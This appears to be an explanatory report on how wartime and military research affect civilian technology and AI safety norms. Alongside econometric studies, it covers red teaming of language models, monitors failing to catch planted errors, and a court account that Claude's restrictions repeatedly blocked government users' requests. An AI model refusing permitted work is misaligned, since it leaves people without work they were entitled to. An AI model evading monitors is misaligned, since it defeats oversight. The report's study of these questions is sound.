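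Much of the demand, however, comes from the police. Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, invested $1.2 billion in Skydio in November 2026 and became the exclusive distributor to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada. Skydio kept control of its defence business (Page, 2026, *Axon invests $1.2B in Skydio after companies reject acquisition*). Police forces are civilian customers, but a drone that follows a suspect is closer to reconnaissance than to crop surveying. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes similar movement among humanitarian, police, border and military uses, such as a flood-mapping system that might later support border surveillance.

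### Can armies return what they borrowed?

Defenders of the first premise can accept that a wartime drone is built from civilian parts. They argue that war still improves those parts, because armies expose them to jamming and rain and mass-produce them, and civilians then get a tougher and cheaper version.

Skydio's camera navigation fits the first half of that reply, but the second half has less support. Military orders may well lower the price of thermal sensors, but in the American drone market security rules have so far pushed civilian prices up. Chatham House (2026), a British think tank, forecasts that heavy investment in military AI could generate spillovers that help smaller countries develop their own niches. The Canadian Science Policy Centre's *Defence Spending as a Catalyst for Innovation* points out that even sophisticated agencies have struggled to turn military breakthroughs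 into commercial products. Jürgen Scheffran, a Hamburg researcher, goes further in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025), arguing that the benefits of military spin-offs are exaggerated because a product designed for one task is rarely the best for the other. As with radar and computing, his point applies better to whole systems than to parts such as navigation software.

Companies could settle much of this with records they already keep. Release notes would show whether a feature appeared in the military model before the civilian one. Flight logs would show whether it helped:

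gain = (A₀ − A₁) − (B₀ − B₁)

Comparing the change in lost connections among civilian drones that received a wartime feature with the change among similar drones that did not gives an estimate of the feature's effect. Suppose that after the update the first group falls from 40 lost connections per 10,000 flights to 10, while the second falls from 40 to 25 because of ordinary improvements. The feature then accounts for 15 of the 30 fewer lost connections in the first group. A similar comparison would work for prices, with thermal sensors in one group and parts that armies hardly buy in the other.

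Checking when a rival with no military customers released the same feature would show how much time the war saved. If DJI's civilian drones gained high-altitude camera navigation in the same year, Skydio's trips to Ukraine made little difference to inspectors outside the United States. Skydio says its customers have flown more than 3.7 million missions, so it probably has enough flights for the first comparison.

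## What economic studies measure

Skydio could compare drones that received a wartime feature with drones that did not. Economists who study whole industries have a harder task, because governments often give research money to industries that are already promising.

Suppose a government puts extra research money into aerospace, where companies already planned to raise their own research spending by 8%, and none into textiles, where companies planned a 1% rise. Simply comparing the two industries would overstate the effect of the government's money by seven percentage points. If the government instead rescues struggling industries, the same comparison can make its money seem harmful.

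### Defence budgets as a natural experiment

One remedy is an instrumental variable, something that changes how much funding an industry gets but has no other link to how much research its companies do. Defence budgets are a good candidate because they follow wars, terrorist attacks and elections, none of which depends on how well an industry such as chemicals is doing.

Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, used this idea to test whether government research money leads companies to spend more of their own. Their instrument was a prediction:

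predicted funding = industry's usual share × national defence research budget

If a country raises its defence research budget from $10 billion to $13 billion after a terrorist attack, and aerospace usually gets 30% of the budget and textiles 0.1%, the predicted increase is $900 million for aerospace and $3 million for textiles. The economists checked whether companies in industries with larger predicted increases spent more of their own money on research the following year, after allowing for what the same industries did in other countries. To keep each government's favouritism out of the calculation, they took the shares from American and French data instead of the country's own.

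The data in the working paper that preceded the article (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) cover 26 industries in 26 mostly rich countries from 1987 to 2009, and French companies from 1980 to 2015.

A 10% rise in government-funded research leads companies to spend 5% to 6% more on their own research, according to the published estimate. Economists call this crowding in. It can happen because a laboratory that the government paid for also serves commercial projects, or because companies could not otherwise borrow enough for research. The opposite, crowding out, is likely when engineers are scarce and public projects hire them away from private ones.

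The estimate relates percentage changes, so the private money that each public dollar brings in is not a fixed 50 or 60 cents but depends on how much the government and companies already spend. Where the government spends $100 million and companies spend $1 billion, a 10% rise in public spending adds $10 million, and the resulting 5% rise in company spending adds $50 million. Where the government spends $1 billion and companies spend $200 million, the same percentages mean $100 million of public money and $10 million of private money.

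A war also raises orders for weapons, and companies that expect more orders might do more research even without a grant. Moretti and his co-authors checked for this in several ways, such as controlling for other military spending, and concluded that it was not a major source of error. Their estimate therefore leaves out most of the effects of fast wartime buying. It also counts all research that companies pay for themselves, so a missile maker's research for its next contract counts the same as a carmaker's research.

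The study also found benefits abroad. When an American defence build-up puts more public money into chemical research, for instance, German chemical companies spend more on research too.

The extra private research raised productivity, but not by much. According to the working paper, if defence research rose by one percentage point of an industry's output, annual productivity growth would increase from 0.98% to 1.06%. That would be a very large rise in research, since the entire US defence research budget in 2016 was about 0.4% of the economy.

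### American research budgets since 1947

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, used the historical record to address the attribution problem. They compiled data on the research money that Congress granted to the Pentagon and to the agencies for energy, space, health and science from 1947 to 2019. They then searched budget documents, committee reports, speeches and newspapers for the reason behind each of 257 large changes. They excluded the 46 that responded to the state of the economy, such as research money in a stimulus package. Congress made the rest for other reasons, such as fear of a missile gap with the Soviet Union.

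They then tracked the economy for 15 years after such changes. Their measure of productivity is total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital that companies use. They measured research as a stock of capital, the accumulated value of past research minus what has gone out of date. The December 2025 version of their paper gives these results, with the productivity figures scaled to a 1% rise in the government's research capital:

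| | Non-defence research | Defence research |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity in the early years | No significant change for several years | Higher from about year 2 to year 8 |
| Productivity by year 15 | About 0.2% higher | No reliable change |
| Private research capital per extra public dollar | Up by at most 20 cents | Up by 85 cents after about five years, later down by as much as 88 cents |
| Use of each extra dollar | Up to 32 cents for basic research | Up to 66 cents for developing products |

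Part of the non-defence gain came from schools, roads and other public works that states and cities built in the same years. Excluding that part, a 1% rise in research capital raised productivity by about 0.11%. The government's research capital is worth about 6% of annual output, so a 1% rise equals about 0.06% of output. Dividing 0.11 by 0.06 gives a return of about 180% a year, before allowing for research going out of date. *The Returns to Government R&D* gives a range of 140% to 210%, and an earlier abstract gave 150% to 300%.

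For defence research, the equivalent of the 0.11% figure ranged from −0.13% to 0.20%, depending on the method, and Fieldhouse and Mertens could not establish whether the effect was positive. They suggest that defence research might do less for companies because the armed forces keep much of it secret and because most of the money pays for developing particular products.

### How both findings could be right

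The two studies' findings are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. Moretti and his co-authors estimated what companies do the year after the government raises its funding, and Fieldhouse and Mertens also found that private research rises in the first years after a defence increase. The later fall in private research appears only when researchers track spending for a decade or more. A company that expands its laboratories for a military build-up may shrink them when the build-up ends.

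Comparing industries can also miss losses elsewhere. If defence money draws engineers from carmakers to aerospace companies, aerospace research grows and car research shrinks. In an industry comparison, the widening gap would look like a benefit of the funding, but total national research might not have changed.

A small benefit would also be very hard to see in national statistics. If the working paper's productivity estimate applied to the whole economy, doubling the US defence research budget would add only about 0.03 percentage points to annual growth. Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimates for defence are far too imprecise to detect or rule out an effect that small.

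The civilian benefit of military research probably depends most on the kind of research. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) examines what happened after the Pentagon, which had been one of the largest funders of American university research, cut that funding by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s. Universities then employed fewer scientists and trained fewer PhDs, and science-based innovation appears to have declined in related technologies. Even the defence industry recruited fewer PhDs. Military funding for basic science seems to have benefited civilians considerably, but it is a small part of most defence research budgets. Ukraine's spending on better drones is much closer to product development, which makes up the rest.

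Other studies of the same period are more favourable to military spending. Fieldhouse and Mertens cite work by Antolin-Diaz and Surico (2025), who found that jumps in military spending led to lasting gains in output and productivity because more of the government's money went to research. Ciaffi, Deleidi and Mazzucato (2026), in *Directed Innovation Policies and the Supermultiplier*, found that American public research between 1947 and 2018 had strong and lasting effects on the economy. Fieldhouse and Mertens think research from the Second World War may have helped productivity in the 1950s, as Gross and Sampat's work on regional invention would suggest, but they lacked the detailed spending records to test this.

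### Police video and commercial software in China

None of these economists measured what happens when a government gives companies data. The closest test comes from China, where police forces hire companies to run facial recognition on video from street cameras. A company might use the same video to train software that it sells to shops.

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, identified 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial recognition software and matched them with nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They called a police contract data-rich if the surrounding prefecture had more surveillance cameras per resident than the median. They used cameras per resident because software learns better from seeing the same face many times. Chinese companies have to register new software with a ministry, so they could count each company's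 products, and they trained a neural network to sort the products by customer.

They then compared companies whose first police contract was data-rich with those whose first was data-poor. Three years after the contract, companies with data-rich contracts had released about 7.7 more commercial products than expected from their earlier output and the industry's trend, compared with about 5.8 more for companies with data-poor contracts. The difference of 1.9 products is the estimated effect of richer data, equal to 20.2% of what companies had released before their contracts. The margin of error runs from about 0.8 to 2.9 products.

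About three-quarters of the increase therefore came with any police contract, regardless of the data involved. Some of that share may reflect money or reputation, and some might have happened without a contract.

Companies that won data-rich contracts were older and better funded, so they might have pulled ahead anyway, but the two groups' output had followed similar paths before the contracts. The result also held when Beraja and colleagues excluded Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections are especially valuable, and when they excluded contracts in a company's home province. It held for subsidiaries whose parent company already had a government contract, where a new contract would have given investors little information. Companies with data-rich contracts also produced about 2.9 more government software products, so the police work did not displace commercial work.

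Beraja and colleagues did not observe what data each company received, so they inferred it from the number of cameras nearby. They also counted products, which may differ greatly in quality and sales. The neural network they used to identify each product's intended customer was correct only about 72% of the time.

They could not tell whether companies reused the video itself or the software they had trained on it, but their study did not depend on the distinction. It matters for Ukraine because the ban on copying footage from Avengers Labs might not cover trained weights. If it doesn't, the weights could bring companies a similar gain.

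### How far battlefield footage resembles police video

The Chinese and Ukrainian governments both hold video that companies could not easily collect, and companies get access to it by working for the state. The state can also supply labels. Chinese police may have photos of residents with their names, and Ukrainian officials check what each strike hit.

The main difference is what the software has to recognise. A shop that wants to follow customers from one camera to another needs face recognition, as the police do, and both use similar cameras to film the same population. A detector trained on armoured vehicles has no such ready civilian buyer. It also goes out of date faster than a face recogniser, because soldiers weld cages onto their vehicles to confuse the software and shoppers don't alter their faces in this way.

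Commercial rights also differ. Chinese companies could evidently build commercial products after working for the police, whereas Ukraine classifies models from its project as military goods.

The Chinese result is therefore most relevant where soldiers and civilians need to recognise the same things, such as small drones in the sky or people in thermal images. A company with access to Ukrainian footage might gain an advantage in those markets if its agreement let it reuse the models it trained. However, Beraja and colleagues point out that giving data to selected companies may discourage new competitors, and that government surveillance can violate people's privacy.

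### Civilian patents that cite military ones

Patents cover far more technologies than any study of a single industry. The 42% citation rate that Caviggioli and colleagues found for military inventions is an average, and the share varied widely by field and country:

| Military inventions | Share that civilian patents later cited |
|---|---|
| Electrical engineering | 64.1% |
| Medical technology | 56.6% |
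| Special machines, including weapons and ammunition | 26.3% |
| First filed in the United States | 64.7% |
| First filed in Russia | 5.0% |

Civilian patents seem to be citing more military inventions in software and electronics. Between the first and second halves of 2002–2009, the number of military computer inventions they cited rose by 30%, while the number of weapons inventions fell by 21%. The first civilian citation took about three and a half years on average, almost exactly as long as the first military one. This is consistent with Schmid's finding that military and civilian patents spread at similar rates.

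The 42% figure probably overstates how much civilian inventors learn from military research. Governments keep some inventions secret, so these never appear in the data, and civilian inventors can hardly learn from them. Also, 43% of the inventions were counted as military only because a defence company or agency had filed them, and some of these may have been ordinary engineering.

*Guns and butter*, a 2025 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, used 116,097 defence patents published between 2012 and 2022 to compare how knowledge moves between the defence and civilian sectors in the United States and China. China produced a large volume of knowledge flows but used them inefficiently. The clearest American advantage was the defence sector's ability to draw on civilian technology. This fits the evidence from drones and language models, where armies have borrowed heavily from civilian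 AI.

### Would civilian research have done more?

Defence research has an opportunity cost, because even if it helps civilians, the same money might have helped them more in a civilian laboratory. Moretti and his co-authors acknowledge that they did not compare defence research with other kinds, so a finding of crowding in cannot show whether defence research was the better use of the money.

Fieldhouse and Mertens's results support it, because they found a high return on non-defence research and no reliable long-run return on defence research. *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 69 foreign economies from 1980 to 2019. When Congress increased research funding by the equivalent of 1% of the federal research stock, foreign productivity was about 1% higher after 12 years, mainly because of non-defence research.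 The gains were concentrated in countries outside the OECD, which Moretti and his co-authors did not study.

However, the objection assumes that the money would otherwise have gone to civilian research. A parliament that rejected a drone programme might instead have lowered taxes or bought artillery shells. In the United States, increases in defence research did not come at the expense of civilian agencies, whose research capital also tended to grow. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, found that recent American deficit-reduction efforts mostly cut defence research and largely spared other research.

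Defence and non-defence research are also less distinct than separate figures for each make them look. Many of the largest changes in non-defence funding were in NASA's budget, especially during the space race, which was itself a contest with the Soviet Union. Excluding NASA gives a similar estimate of the return, but a much less certain one. Some of the best evidence for civilian research therefore comes from a large, urgent government mission that did not involve weapons.

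The opportunity cost of hiring engineers for defence is harder to avoid, as Israel's shortage of hardware specialists shows. A country under attack may still be right to hire them, because its survival has value that productivity statistics do not count.

### The wars and AI systems of the 2020s

None of these studies estimates what the wars in Ukraine and Gaza have done for civilian technology. The international data on private research end in 2009, the Chinese contracts in 2019 and the American productivity figures in 2021. Nearly all the data predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022.

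In American data, the productivity gains from non-defence research became clear only after about eight years, so research that governments began to fund in 2022 might not show up in productivity figures until after 2030. The lag could be shorter for AI, since a company can download a model in minutes, but nobody has estimated it for military AI.

The usual measures would also miss much of the transfer into civilian AI. If a civilian company retrained a battlefield detector without filing a patent, patent data would not show the transfer, and the company's research budget might fall because it had saved money on labelling. Most of the studies measure research funding, while armies at war spend heavily on finished equipment. The evidence on buying comes from other settings, such as American factories in the 1940s and the peacetime Air Force awards that Howell and colleagues studied.

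Ukraine's defence ministry could in principle repeat the Chinese comparison with the companies that use Avengers Labs, but it would have too few of them. Beraja and colleagues had about 900 companies with police contracts, and their estimate of 1.9 extra products had a standard error of 0.55. With the roughly 30 companies that were using Avengers Labs in September 2026, the standard error would be about three products, which is larger than the estimated effect.

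## Safety methods that civilian AI took from military engineering

Military programmes have passed several safety methods to civilian industry, and some AI developers now use them, occasionally citing the military standard by number. These methods leave few traces in the patents and research spending that economists can count. In 1946 William Stieglitz, an American aircraft engineer, pointed out that when an accident does not happen, nobody can prove which design feature prevented it.

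### Missiles that blew up in their silos

In the early 1960s, four of the US Air Force's 71 Atlas F nuclear missiles exploded in their silos during tests, all within 18 months of the fleet entering service. The Air Force had usually blamed accidents on pilots, but these missiles had no pilots. MIT engineer Leveson (2013) explains in *An Introduction to System Safety* that each designer was responsible for the reliability of one part, so problems between parts went unnoticed until it was too late.

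Engineers responded with a discipline called system safety. It starts from hazards, conditions that could lead to harm, because a machine can do harm even when none of its parts has failed. Leveson's example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Its leg sensors and software each worked as specified, but the software probably read a jolt from the opening legs as a touchdown and cut the engines while the craft was still in the air.

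According to the Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000), the Air Force's 1962 requirements for missile contractors already contained the core of the method. Contractors had to identify and classify hazards during design, then deal with them in this order of preference:

1. Change the design to minimise the hazard.
2. Add a safety device.
3. Add a warning.
4. Write a special procedure.

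If a delivery drone's propellers could cut someone, the best fix might be to enclose the propellers, and the worst would be to tell customers to stand back.

Minuteman became the first missile with a safety programme written into its contract, and in July 1969 the Pentagon extended the approach to all the services in a standard, MIL-STD-882. NASA, a civilian agency, was already working this way. After a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule in 1967, NASA hired General Electric and others to write safety procedures. Leveson says that NASA modelled much of its programme on the Air Force's, and that many of the same engineers and companies worked on both.

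It is harder to show that the method works. Through 1981 the Navy's F-14 fighter, whose airframe had a formal system safety programme, had 5.77 accidents from material failure per 100,000 flying hours. The older F-4, which had no such programme, had 9.52. But the two aircraft also differed in technology, contractors and operating conditions, according to the handbook.

Civilian AI developers took up the standard directly. In 2022 OpenAI published *A hazard analysis framework for code synthesis large language models*, written for Codex, its code-writing model. The framework graded harms by severity, using new categories for language models. The paper's first author, Heidy Khlaaf, later wrote that the work had adapted MIL-STD-882E, the current version of the standard. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), she recommended that other AI developers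 build on the standard, but conceded that it was unclear how to apply such a framework to a model with countless uses. She proposed an approach from self-driving cars, where developers first define the conditions in which a system is meant to work, then look for hazards within them.

AI companies have adopted these methods unevenly. The leading companies all publish safety frameworks, but Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that the frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts without describing any systematic search for hazards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some frameworks include basic risk matrices, which grade hazards by severity and likelihood.

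Mylius suggests a newer technique, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed because the older ones worked poorly for software. Analysts map who or what controls each process, then ask how each command could cause harm, for instance by arriving too late. In a Google pilot on service reliability, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that, if they had done the analysis earlier, would probably have led them to prevent at least four major incidents.

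Military developers also borrow civilian safety methods. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) explains how they can use the car industry's safety standard, because the military standard gives little detail on which precautions suit which level of risk.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with single parts and works up to the consequences of their failure. The US military developed it in the 1940s to find out which failures would matter most before they happened, and documented it in 1949. According to ECRI's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2019), NASA used it for Apollo, Ford adopted it during the controversy over its Pinto car, and hospitals later adapted it. However, Barsalou's *75 Years of FMEAs* (2024) found that authors disagree about who invented the method and when, and that Ford and Toyota were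 both using it before 1977, the year some give for Ford's adoption.

An analyst gives each possible failure three scores, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies them:

RPN = S × O × D

S is the severity of the effect, O is how often the failure occurs, and D is how hard it is to catch before it does harm. The product, called the risk priority number, shows engineers what to work on first, as IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)* explains. An entry for a delivery drone that loses its landing camera might look like this, with invented scores:

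| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part and function | Downward camera, checks that the landing spot is clear |
| Failure mode | Picture freezes |
| Cause | Loose connector |
| Effect | Drone lands on someone who has since walked into the spot |
| Scores | S = 9, O = 3, D = 8 |
| Risk priority number | 216 |
| Action | If the newest picture is over half a second old, stop descending and climb |
| Scores after the action | S = 9, O = 3, D = 2, giving 54 |

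The detection score starts high because a frozen picture, unlike a black one, looks normal to the software. The entry also shows a weakness of multiplying the scores. A dented parcel with scores of 2, 7 and 5 would get 70 and rank above a failure that could injure someone, so a sensible team also looks at the severity score on its own.

Khlaaf considers FMEA a poor fit for AI. The method assumes that parts fail at random and at rates engineers can measure, as connectors do. A detector that mistakes a pond for tarmac doesn't fail this way, because every drone with the same weights may make the same mistake over the same pond. How often it happens depends mainly on where the drones fly.

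Others have adapted the method anyway. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends it to failures in training data, software tools, organisations, and communication between AI agents. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), Boston, Hanson and colleagues combined FMEA with the four severity levels of MIL-STD-882E to sort the failures of an AI system that checks audit documents. In 220 runs on synthetic documents, their rules sent 243 critical findings to people and left 10,210 marginal ones to automatic tracking.

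However, the monitors could not distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones, because faults in how the stages of the system fitted together hid the difference. The Atlas engineers had the same trouble, which part-by-part analysis is most likely to miss.

### Red teaming

According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the US military used the term "red team" by the 1960s for people who modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, while a blue team represented the United States. The military needed to see its own plans as an enemy would.

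Computer security firms took the term "red teaming" from the military and used it for staged attacks that test whether an organisation notices an intruder and responds. The term then spread to AI. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* describes how thousands of people at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023 tried to make eight language models misbehave, for example by getting them to state a wrong answer to a maths problem with confidence. Red teaming is now routine at the large AI companies.

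Civilian AI has kept the military term "red teaming" more faithfully than the method. Khlaaf points out that AI testers usually probe a model for harmful answers and developers then update the model, so nobody measures how well an organisation detects an attack. She would call this boundary testing or stress testing, which software engineers have long done. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking but has narrowed to a search for flaws in single models, ignoring the people and systems around them.

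*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) proposes merging AI red teams with computer security red teams, which already have formal rules of engagement and experience imitating realistic attackers. The merger would bring AI testing closer to the original military practice. For now, a company's claim that it has red-teamed its model is little evidence of how rigorous the test was.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

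During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Patriot missile batteries fired 11 times at what they took to be enemy missiles. Nine of the targets were ballistic missiles, but the other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and three airmen died. Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16, according to SpaceNews.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, still called Patriot's performance a substantial success. Both judgements can be right, because when nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a tiny error rate can make mistakes a large share of engagements. Suppose the batteries tracked 20,000 friendly flights and misclassified one in 10,000. They would have fired on two friendly aircraft and only nine real missiles, so 18% of their engagements would have been mistakes.

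Hawley (2007), an Army researcher who investigated Patriot's failures, traced their history in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. Operational tests had shown that Patriot's software could misclassify aircraft, but developers did not fully correct this and instructors did not teach crews about it. As engineers automated more functions over 25 years, soldiers went from operating the weapon to mainly supervising it. The Army still trained them in routine drills and often put inexperienced people in key positions.

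The 1991 Gulf War had made matters worse, because Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi missiles and its units concluded that they should react quickly and trust the system without question. In 2003 commanders also expected heavy missile attacks and set the batteries to work largely automatically, as MIT Technology Review reported. Combat experience can therefore lead operators to trust a system too much.

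Researchers call unwarranted reliance on a machine's recommendations automation bias. Hawley's team advised the Army to redesign Patriot's controls so that soldiers really made the firing decisions, and to train crews to a higher level of expertise. The Defense Science Board added that simulations should include confusing situations and surprises that nobody had briefed the crews about.

The Patriot case reached civilian engineers quickly. By May 2004, a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare had compared Patriot crews with air traffic controllers and nuclear plant operators, who also watch for long periods and then have to act fast. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* applies the same idea to drivers who rely too heavily on Tesla's driving software.

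Researchers had described the problem before the war, and Hawley's explanation rests on a 1997 paper by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley on how people misuse automation. The shootdowns gave teachers a well-investigated case of it. The lesson did not prevent every repetition. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both crew members ejected safely.

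### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023 as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Its main requirements are that:

- commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force";
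- the weapon stops or asks an operator if it cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area;
- trained operators can read its status and switch its functions on and off;
- developers test it in realistic conditions against an adapting enemy and follow MIL-STD-882E.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces field them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. This exception matters more when governments are under pressure to loosen such rules.

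Several of these provisions would have helped in 2003, although the directive does not mention Patriot. The reviews might not have helped, because the directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a base against sudden or massed attack, which nearly describes a Patriot battery.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for leaving the phrase about human judgment as ambiguous as before. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee nevertheless approved a draft that would write it into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

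The directive does not cover unarmed drones or any other autonomous system that is not a weapon. Its closest civilian counterpart is probably Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. The article also addresses automation bias. The similar wording is weak evidence of copying, because European data protection law already restricted purely automated decisions about people in 1995, 17 years before the Pentagon issued the first version of its directive.

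The phrase "human in the loop" also misleads people about what the two fields share. In weapons policy it usually means that a person selects each target, while in AI development it can mean someone who labels training data or corrects a model's answers. Khlaaf warns that companies may use such people to shift responsibility and avoid further safety measures.

### Wartime speed or slow repair?

The dates suggest that these methods developed slowly, as engineers corrected failures. Engineers were presenting papers on designing for safety in 1946, but the Pentagon's common standard did not appear until 1969. The first military manual on failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) dates from 1949, and red teams date from the Cold War. Haste did contribute, since the Atlas missiles failed partly because the Air Force was fielding unfamiliar technology with little time to learn from experience. But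 the method came from investigating the missile explosions, which happened without any enemy attack.

That history may also explain why AI developers look to missile engineering. Leveson contrasts missile engineering with nuclear power and airlines, which developed their own safety methods while changing designs slowly. Missile engineers had too little experience to rely on, so they had to use analysis to anticipate accidents. Companies that release a new AI model every few months have a similar problem.

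Ukraine's drone makers mostly follow what Air Force engineers called "fly-fix-fly", the practice that system safety replaced. They build a drone, see how it fails at the front and change the next batch. This is sensible for a cheap aircraft with nobody aboard. The contractor's share of the F-14 safety programme cost about $5 million over ten years. That was less than a third of the price of one fighter, but it would buy 10,000 drones at $500 each, and few makers of single-use drones would spend that much to prevent crashes.

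Safety methods could be more worthwhile for larger machines, especially if they fly over a country's own troops or towns. Ukraine also records failures in far greater detail than missile engineers could, through flight logs, strike videos and the combat test reports that Resolution 489 requires. Someone still has to study those records to find the causes, and armies tend to do that after the fighting. The work is slow even in peacetime. In 2024 the committee reviewing MIL-STD-882E had identified 62 gaps and was planning six meetings to discuss them, according to a presentation published by NDIA, an American defence industry association.

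Civilian engineers also need access to the military's findings. The Army's inquiry reports on the Patriot shootdowns were classified, as was the Defense Science Board's full report. Civilian engineers could learn from the case because the board released a summary and Hawley published an unclassified study. Ukraine's accident records would need to be made public in a similar way before they could help delivery drone makers.

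## How war changes the limits placed on civilian AI

A safety norm is a limit that developers, buyers or states expect each other to keep, whether or not a law requires it. Unlike a method such as failure mode and effects analysis, which an engineer can adopt alone, a norm depends on what other people expect. It can survive a company breaking it as long as customers and rivals object, but it weakens when violations no longer surprise anyone.

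War can change such a norm in four ways. AI companies may rewrite their rules on military work, buyers may accept a combat record as proof of safety, governments may use wartime systems on civilians, and lawmakers may exempt armies from rules that everyone else must follow. Any limit on civilian AI lost this way counts against the benefits of wartime technology, though both the loss and the benefits might have come without a war.

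### What OpenAI and Google gave up

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company then rewrote the page and dropped the second phrase, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported. The new version still barred people from using the service to develop weapons or hurt anyone. A spokesperson said OpenAI wanted principles that were easy to remember and hoped to do some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA. Khlaaf, who had led the hazard analysis of OpenAI's Codex, told The Intercept that the new wording emphasized legality instead of safety. Much of what armies do is lawful, so a rule that only requires users to obey the law allows most of what the old military ban prohibited.

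In 2018, after an outcry over its work on Project Maven, Google let the Pentagon contract lapse and published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates international norms, according to Data Center Dynamics. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Google's *Responsible AI* explained that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. The company now promises to respect international law and human rights and to check that a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the American privacy group EPIC, criticised the new language as vague.

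Google announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon in April 2026. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, stopped work the next day, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. Her first work there was on software to route electricity through the grid more efficiently. Hers is a single case, but it shows that military contracts can drive away people who came to do civilian work.

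Neither OpenAI nor Google gave a particular war as its reason for relaxing its limits on military use. The fighting in Gaza made OpenAI's timing controversial, and the war in Ukraine had raised military interest in AI, but large contracts and rivalry between states would have encouraged the same changes in peacetime. War probably made the changes easier to defend in public. The best reply to critics is that elected governments need good software and that a ban on all military use also rules out harmless work such as processing supply orders. This is a fair objection to OpenAI's old rule but a weaker defence of Google's change, because Google's 2018 list already allowed military work that did not involve weapons or abusive surveillance.

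### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026, the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted permission to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had worked on the government's classified networks, but its contracts excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
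| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 27 February to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally declares Claude a supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The department orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 27 August | A federal judge in San Francisco rules for Anthropic |
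| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington rules for the department, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The dates up to March come from the appeals court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026).

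Anthropic's chief executive explained its reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He did not object to military work as such, and called partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine vital to defending democracy. He opposed fully autonomous weapons mainly because he considered today's leading AI models too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person. He also pointed out that American agencies can legally buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine these records into a full picture of anyone's life, so a limit that only followed the law would still allow the surveillance he feared.

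The two courts reached opposite results partly because they ruled on different measures. In August, Judge Rita Lin struck down a designation under one law and blocked the government-wide ban and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. She found that the government had punished the company for its views, though she accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers. She also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a danger (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

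The appeals court considered a parallel designation under a 2018 procurement law. Its majority accepted that a model with too many built-in limits might shut down during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract barred its use in an ongoing overseas operation. The majority concluded that the president and the secretary must weigh such risks.

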